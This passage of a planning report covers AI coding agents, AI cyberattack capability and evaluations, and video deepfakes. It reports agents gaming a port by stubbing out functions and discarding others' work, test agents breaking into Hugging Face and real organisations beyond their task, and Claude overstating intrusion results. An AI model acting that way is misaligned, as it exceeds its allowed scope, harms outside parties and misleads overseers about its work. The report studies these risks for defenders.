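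A new model is not necessarily a better tool for programmers. Benaich considered Claude Opus 5 a step back from Opus 4.6, but thought Opus 5.5 was good again. A late 2026 post in the newsletter thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and its writer kept using mostly Opus 5.5. These are two users' impressions, but they are a reason to track the best model available for a job and not just the latest release.

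### The Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its command-line program gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. With agents, it took him 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at list prices for model use. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5, so his account is also good publicity for his employer.

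Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 Claude agents worked at once. One agent translated a file, two others saw only the resulting changes and were told to find faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. At first, some agents ran commands that hid or discarded the others' work, so Sumner forbade those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code.

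The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code worked yet. The agents had to fix some 16,000 compiler errors before they could start on the failing tests. When Sumner told them to make everything compile, they replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones until he changed the reviewers' instructions. By the end, the new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks on some platforms, and he had not skipped or deleted any tests.

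The port still introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a step ran in the version for testing but was dropped without warning from the version for users. Some outside evidence indicates that the port works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new Bun already runs on a very large number of computers.

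Sumner started with unusually good conditions. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests did not depend on the language. He also knew the code well enough to recognise a bad shortcut. A team with an idea for a new product has neither an existing program to copy nor a ready-made set of tests. The port is good evidence that agents can translate a large, well-tested program under expert supervision, but weak evidence that they can design a new one.

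### More code than software

AI now writes a substantial share of new code, but estimates vary with the sample and the method of detection. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) finds signs of agent use in 32.5% of sampled pull requests on public GitHub up to late September. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in the open repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. That figure is a minimum, because AI use often leaves no trace. Anthropic reports that, by its own measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. These shares don't measure how much more software people produce.

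Early studies disagreed about whether AI makes programmers faster. Controlled experiments on isolated tasks found that programmers worked 21% to 56% faster with AI, but METR's 2025 randomized trial found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with it. The trial was well designed, but agents have improved so much since then that its result is weak evidence about programmers in late 2026.

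In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company until April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer had told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46.

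The developers chose for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even 1.46 is uncertain. Two alternative methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods attribute part of AI's effect to the general upward trend. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that staff did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones. The 12% was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an organisation with a lot of old software should expect less from AI than one starting afresh.

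Human reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring about obvious faults but less so about security holes, which can go unnoticed for years.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens after code is written. They matched each of more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users.

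| Output | Level after adoption, with 1 as the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain from AI shrinks as work gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

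A simple version of their model shows how severe this is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, give both equal weight, and start each at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

Output = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding more code can't raise it beyond that. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weight on human effort produces a ceiling.

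More new apps are appearing in several of the app stores that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps has not risen in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the data do not show which.

### What this means for an adversary's software

An attacker who will use a program only once can skip some of the reviewing and maintenance that slow down a software company. So for small, disposable tools, the factor of 2.8 for commits is a more cautious planning figure than the 1.3 for releases. A state building a large system that must work for years has to integrate, test and maintain it, so 1.3 is a better starting point for that kind of project.

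If a group of criminal programmers used to produce ten new tools a year, a defender might now plan for 13 to 28. Both ends of that range come from data on legitimate developers on GitHub, and they measure only quantity, not any improvement AI makes to each tool. The group may also be short of something other than code, such as stolen passwords or people to move the money.

Bun's port, which translated an existing program, took 11 days instead of an estimated year of calendar time, making it about 33 times faster. An adversary who has a working program and good tests for it could plausibly move it to a new language or type of computer within weeks. A filter that recognises the old program's code might then miss the new version, so defenders should rely more on recognising what a program does. Adversaries will seldom have a test suite as thorough as Bun's, though agents can write some of the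 missing tests.

A state or a successful gang could afford the estimated $165,000, and the actual price may be lower. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by thezvi, calculates that a $200 monthly subscription includes Claude Fable 5.2 usage worth $2,460 at list prices. At that rate, $165,000 of usage would take about 67 subscriptions for a month, or roughly $13,400. The provider would have a good chance of noticing 67 accounts working on one malicious project. An adversary could avoid that risk by using an open-weight model, but would have to pay for the computers and might have to accept a weaker model.

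Expertise is harder to buy. Sumner knew which commands to forbid and could tell when the agents were cheating. A novice with the same budget would probably have ended up with a program that compiled but did nothing. Over the next year or two, defenders should expect groups that already have good programmers to gain the most.

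## Attacks on computer networks

An agent that can repair a large program can often find a way to break into one. Both jobs involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it fails, testing the guess and trying again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, thinks skill at cyberattack is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises. By late 2026 the best models could take over a well-protected simulated network, and criminals were using cheaper models against real companies.

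### The stages of an attack

Most attacks on a network go through similar stages. The attacker finds out which systems the target has and which he can reach. He gets into one through a flaw in its software, a stolen password or an employee he has tricked. From there he gains wider access and moves to other machines until he reaches what he came for, which he then copies, locks or breaks. Throughout, he has to avoid being noticed by anyone watching the network or act faster than they can respond.

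Models now do at least part of the work at each stage of an attack. The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes real intrusions in which ARTEX, a tool that connects language models to hacking software, automated work from the first survey of the target to the theft of data.

Avoiding detection seems to be the weakest stage of a network attack for AI models. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at all the short tasks in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had averaged 94% and 85% respectively. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If that holds more widely, spending on detecting intruders has lost less of its value than spending on keeping them out.

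### How fast the tasks have grown

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to hacking. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second, so a planner's two-year projection based on the November estimate would be about a quarter of one based on the February estimate.

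Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which would take 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview appeared little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its day. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a new trend or a single break from the old one.

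The measure has much the same faults as METR's. AISI timed people on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Its longest task takes 12 hours, which is too short to measure the best models. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The trend before Mythos Preview is fairly solid, though, because leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

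### Simulated networks

Short tasks don't test whether a model can sustain an attack, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 runs.

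| Model | Range | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

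With only ten runs, two equally good models would produce a gap as large as three against six about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, where the earlier one had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Since both versions have the same name, a planner who watches only for new product launches can miss this kind of improvement.

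These two ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the usual defensive software is missing. The model also isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, whereas a real intruder who makes repeated attempts may be detected and removed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access.

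### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from network security specialists. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and has stronger controls and automated protection on its computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the builders planted no route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

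GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs, which makes it very likely that its true success rate there is above 78%. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and that an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The headline time of about five hours was for the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Bun port cost $165,000 at list prices, which would pay for almost a thousand GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median cost.

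The result has large caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated the test. A setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without a password. This matters less to planners who already assume that somebody will eventually click on a malicious link and let an attacker in. One standard Windows protection was off, and the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or security team.

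The lack of a security team in the test matters more, though how much depends on the hours a real team works. An intruder who starts at 5 p.m. has 16 hours before staff return at 9 a.m., just longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Over a weekend the intruder has 64 hours, which is enough for the older model's median run too. The absence of defenders in the test is therefore little reassurance for a hospital that monitors its network only during office hours.

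The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some British company networks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. It does not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

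Tests on real products are less one-sided. Irregular gave the models 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Astra solved a larger share of the challenges labelled hard (39%) than of those labelled medium (30%), so the labels, which are based on predicted difficulty, are a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve.

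Industrial equipment may be no safer than office computers. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests in which the consultancy Booz Allen gave models access to industrial control systems they had not seen before, in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one case took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the controls. This is weaker evidence than AISI's because it comes from one firm's own laboratory.

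### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI rates the dangerous capabilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the next level, Critical.

A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

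Irregular, however, reports that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and each tester chose its own targets. Before relying on either, a planner should ask which protections were switched on and whether their own organisation has them. The ratings, which came seven months apart, are also a poor measure of how fast capabilities have grown, because a company's decision to apply one depends partly on how cautious it is.

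OpenAI says the safeguards it released with Astra reduce the risk enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts the most advanced functions to selected users, so persistent attackers risk losing access. These measures cover only the copies of the model that OpenAI runs. AISI has found that recent open-weight models, which users can run themselves, are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

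### Attacks by people using AI

The first widely discussed case came in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

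Several security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruder, so outsiders could not check its claims. It also sells AI for defence and gains from a reputation for powerful models. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

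The figure of 80% to 90% is still hard to verify, so planners shouldn't rely on it. Independent evidence has since supported the broader claim that an agent can run most of an intrusion. AISI's tests on cyber ranges show that models can do this, and the FBI alert of 13 November 2026 shows that people are using them to do it.

According to the FBI, various hostile actors have used the ARTEX tool since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. Some intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, left more than 2,250 other organisations open to intrusion. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies continued to spread.

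Evidence from software projects suggested that skilled groups would gain the most from agents. But the FBI says in its alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Somebody skilled packaged the expertise in a tool that others then used. Planners should therefore watch for ready-made attack tools as well as new models.

The attackers also mostly used cheap Chinese models, although the tool works with American frontier models too. Models well below the frontier were evidently already capable enough to attack poorly defended targets, so planners who waited for criminals to obtain something like Astra would start too late.

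Good counts of AI-assisted attacks are scarce. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, disabled some of its online services for days. Part of the rise in reports may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI after the publicity.

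It is also easy to blame AI without evidence. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence connecting the tool to the outages that hit American banks, airports and office software in the same week as the FBI alert. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change what they want.

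### Intrusions with no hostile user

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, and about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

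Other organisations had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The same month, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused the riskiest tests. By October, AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

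Ten in 122 is 8%. At that rate, ten runs would have a 57% chance of producing at least one such action. The rate should be far lower for ordinary users, who don't give agents hacking challenges with the filters off, but they run vastly more agents.

Whether newer models behave better depends on the test. OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident and included tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later the same month, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Training against one kind of misbehaviour evidently doesn't remove the others.

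These cases fit the usual definition of a threat badly. The agents had the capability and their operators gave them the opportunity, but no person intended harm. The cases resemble what DHS calls a hazard, except that an agent can adapt to the defences it meets. Planners need to account for them as a separate source of harm.

A list of enemies no longer covers everyone who might attack. Hugging Face had no reason to regard OpenAI as hostile, and an organisation may become a target only because it holds something useful for an agent's task. Even if the number of criminals stays the same, the number of incidents will depend on how many agents are running and how well their operators supervise them. Threats of retaliation don't deter an agent, though the prospect of paying damages may make its operator more careful.

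Unlike a criminal, an operator who learns that their AI agent has gone wrong will normally want to stop it, so it helps to know in advance how to reach the security teams of the main AI companies. An organisation should also include its own agents in the plan. Limiting what each agent can reach and recording what it does reduce the harm, whether the agent goes wrong by itself or a criminal takes control of it.

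### Whether patching can keep pace

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, organisers planted 70 flaws in software. The seven teams' AI systems together found 54 (77%) and repaired 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

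The remaining 27 flaws are a problem for the defenders because, as with the hospital's ten repairs, one open flaw may be enough for an attacker. An attacker with exactly the same tools as the defenders would find the same 54 flaws, 11 of them still open. An attacker whose tools found the same share of flaws but missed different ones would find about 77% of the 27, or 21. Both sides have better tools now, so these numbers are out of date.

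OpenAI has responded by giving defenders the advanced functions first. Selected testers got Astra's full cyber abilities at launch, with wider access for defensive work to follow. This head start helps a software company that can search its own code and release a fix immediately. It helps a hospital less, because the hospital has to wait for the fix, check that it won't disrupt important systems and install it on every machine.

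An invented example shows how much the installation time matters. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers with a newly announced flaw, and every ten days it updates half of those still vulnerable. If attackers need 30 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, 125 computers are still vulnerable when the attack is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, 933 are still vulnerable. To get back to 125, the organisation would have to update half of the remaining computers every eight hours. This agrees with the NCSC's advice, reported by Help Net Security, to patch within hours rather than days.

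Some organisations can do that for their internet-facing computers, but few can do it for everything they own, and some old industrial and medical equipment can't take updates at all. Patching also doesn't close several ways in. Among large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual figures, 88% of incidents began by one of four routes, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Two of them exploit exposed applications and remote services. The other two, deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, can work even when the software has no flaws.

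Faster patching is therefore necessary but will not be enough. Automated defence during an attack may eventually help. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender cut attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, but the company is describing its own technology and the range is very wide.

For now, a hospital with a scanner that nobody can update should take it off the internet and separate it from the rest of the network. The hospital should also have staff or a contractor watch its network for intruders at night, and regularly test that it can restore its records from backups. These measures work against a criminal with a new tool, a state, or another company's runaway AI agent, and none requires the hospital to know about the flaw before the attack.

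## Video generation and deception

A company that has installed every software patch can still lose money when an employee acts on a fake message. A video call used to be a good way to check such a message, because few criminals could imitate a familiar face and voice. By late 2026, anyone could turn a written description into half a minute of realistic video with sound for a few dollars. In controlled studies, people are only somewhat better than chance at telling generated clips from real ones. There is much weaker evidence that such clips have changed what large numbers of people believe.

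### How a diffusion model makes video

Most video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real clip and mixes random noise into it:

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

Here x₀ is the original clip as a list of numbers, ε is noise of the same size, and x_t is the noisy clip at step t. The value a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the clip remains. A neural network receives the noisy clip, the step number and a caption c, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average squared error:

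Loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. Suppose a_t is 0.64, a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and its noise is −1. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network correctly predicts −1, the program can recover the original as (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. One pixel gives no clue to its own noise, so the network has to use the caption and the rest of the clip. It therefore learns what usually goes together, such as how a coat moves when its wearer turns.

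To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and the user's description. The network predicts the noise and the program removes part of it, repeating these steps often dozens of times. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so a user who dislikes the first result can ask for another.

Video contains too many numbers to process efficiently in this way. Five seconds at 768 × 512 pixels and 24 frames a second contain about 142 million. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim describe in *Synthetic Realities* (2025) how LTX-Video, a model from the company Lightricks, first compresses video 192-fold, which would leave about 740,000 numbers. The diffusion model works on this smaller version, and a decoder turns the result back into video. A single Nvidia H100 chip can produce five seconds of video this way in two seconds.

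Models of this type divide the compressed clip into patches, each covering a small area over a few frames, and compare every patch with every other. This helps keep a face the same throughout the clip. But doubling a clip's length quadruples the number of comparisons, so long clips take a lot of computation. Some newer models generate sound together with the picture, so that lips match words and the sound of a crash comes when the cars collide.

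### From silent fragments to clips with dialogue

Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video, which both made short, silent clips, appeared in autumn 2022. Make-A-Video learned what things look like from captioned images and how they move from uncaptioned video, so Meta did not need a large collection of captioned video. Imagen Video used a chain of models, some of which added frames or detail.

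The tools open to the public in 2023 were worse. In one famous clip from that spring, Will Smith eats spaghetti while his face and hands change shape. The investor Justine Moore recalls in *There is no God Tier video model* (2025) that even in early 2024 it was hard to get more than three or four seconds of video, and people in the clips sometimes melted into the ground.

| System | Date | Clip length | Resolution | Sound |
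|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen Video | October 2022 | about 5 seconds | 1280 × 768 | no |
| Stable Video Diffusion | November 2023 | 2–4 seconds | up to 1024 × 576 | no |
| Sora, as demonstrated | February 2024 | up to 60 seconds | up to 1080p | no |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 seconds | up to 1080p | yes |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | 10–15 seconds | 720p in the standard version | yes |
| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 30 seconds, extendable | 4K | yes |

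Clip length grew about sixfold from Imagen Video to Seedance 2.5, doubling roughly every 17 months, which is much slower than the growth of time horizons in software. But length is a poor measure of the threat, because a forger can join short clips together and many real videos of emergencies last only a few seconds. Veo 3's clips were shorter than Sora's, but the addition of speech made them far more useful for deception.

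OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compares the first Sora to GPT-1, the company's first GPT language model, because video generation was starting to seem to work. OpenAI released that Sora to customers in December 2024, ten months after demonstrating it, and closed the Sora product in April 2026. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reports that OpenAI's finance chief blamed a shortage of computing power. The app had also lost its early popularity. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company is considering bringing it back. The closure did little to limit forgers, who could use many other generators.

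Seedance 2.5, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, is one of the leading systems of late 2026. Users can give it up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound recordings to follow, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). This helps film-makers keep a character consistent. It would equally help someone impersonate a finance director using collected recordings, if the provider's rules allowed it. Kobsik (2026), in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*, puts the maximum clip length for Google's Gemini Omni Flash at about 10 seconds. FLUX 3, from the German company Black Forest Labs, makes clips of up to 20 seconds and has a version that controls robots, according to AI Central's *Specializing the Studio*.

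Consistency has improved less evenly. The Decoder's *Runway’s Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark* lists faults in the model that its developer, Runway, admitted in late 2025. Doors opened before anyone pushed the handle, objects vanished after something briefly hid them, and badly aimed shots still scored. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) found in January that models still struggled with dance. A forger can avoid such scenes, or generate many versions and keep the best.

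### What preference ratings measure

Researchers compare video generators mainly by asking people which of two clips they prefer. In the arena run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, voters see two clips made from the same description without knowing which model made which. The votes produce Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected share of votes for A is:

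P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

When two models have equal ratings, voters prefer each one 50% of the time. They prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time when the gap is 100 points, and 76% when it is 200 points.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, in a copy from about June 2026, has ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied at 1,211 points, with Kling 3.0 Omni third at 1,099. With a 112-point lead, either model would be expected to win 66% of votes against Kling. Without sound, HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points, so the best model for a forger depends partly on whether the video needs speech. Arena (2026), a separate voting site, ranked ByteDance first and Alibaba second in May, with ByteDance 85 points ahead of Google. Scores from the two sites can't be compared directly because each scale has its own starting point and set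 of models.

In October 2025 Moore suspected that progress was levelling off because video could hardly look more real than real life. The June ratings are evidence against an early plateau. Seedance 2.0, from March 2026, was 139 points above Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025, so voters would prefer it about 69% of the time. The leading models' ratings have since converged. In late 2026 the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which rates models on animating a still image, were within two points of one another. The uncertainty on each rating was at least 15 points, so the ratings don't show which of the three is best.

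The progress of open-weight models, which people can use unsupervised, matters more to a planner. In June the best open-weight model with sound, LTX-2.3 Fast, was 235 points behind the leaders, and voters would have preferred Seedance 2.0 to it about 79% of the time. On a later Artificial Analysis list, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, MiniMax H3 is 323 points above LTX-2.3 Fast. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (Sutter, 2026) reports that an open-weight model was among the top three in the arena by 13 November 2026. A forger who wanted near-frontier quality without supervision therefore had to wait only months.

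Prices in the June copy ran from $0.30 to $30 for a minute of video. MiniMax H3 costs $4.80 a minute through its developer's service, so a forger could make a hundred attempts at a 15-second clip for $120 and keep only the best one.

Elo ratings measure which clip people like, but a forger needs one that people will believe is real. Voters may reward rich colours and smooth camera movement, even though a shaky, badly lit clip may look more like something a bystander filmed.

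### Whether people can tell

Fast Company's *China's new AI video tools close the uncanny valley for good* said in February 2026 that the output of Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 was indistinguishable from film, but experimental results are more mixed.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes. Each participant saw nine real clips and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, and called 61.5% of the generated clips and 36.5% of the real ones AI-made. A viewer's suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a clip is AI-made. If one clip in ten is generated, a clip that a typical participant calls AI-made has only about a 16% chance of being generated.

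People were also poor judges of their own skill. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Participants whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share clips they thought were real. This is a correlation, and the study recorded only what participants said they would share. The data date from November 2025, so even the newest study tested generators that are now a year old.

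Stronger generators fool people more often. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) tested nine generators by having them continue the opening frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as AI-made, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones. They recognised 45.1% of the clips from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. Starting from a real image makes the test realistic, because a propagandist can easily find a photograph of the place they want to show.

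Viewers may not notice fakes unconsciously either. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 40 people, whose gaze depended on whether they thought a clip was real but not on whether it actually was. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference in how people watch real and generated clips.

Sarfraz and colleagues tested 87 people on 36 silent clips and found 60% accuracy overall. Participants recognised 79% of clips that LTX-Video had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. There were only six clips of each kind, so the percentages depend as much on which clips were chosen as on the models. The researchers report a general bias towards suspecting AI, but their averages imply that participants called slightly under half of all the clips AI-generated. Participants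 were suspicious of real natural scenery, though, and accepted it as real only 48% of the time.

All these experiments differ from ordinary life. People in the detection tasks were told to look for fakes, which probably helped them. Removing the sound could have made fakes harder to spot by hiding clues, or easier by hiding a convincing voice. Sarfraz and colleagues cite earlier research in which listeners took an AI imitation of a voice for the real person about 80% of the time. A planner should assume that an unprepared employee will miss a good fake at least half the time.

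### Fraud and war footage

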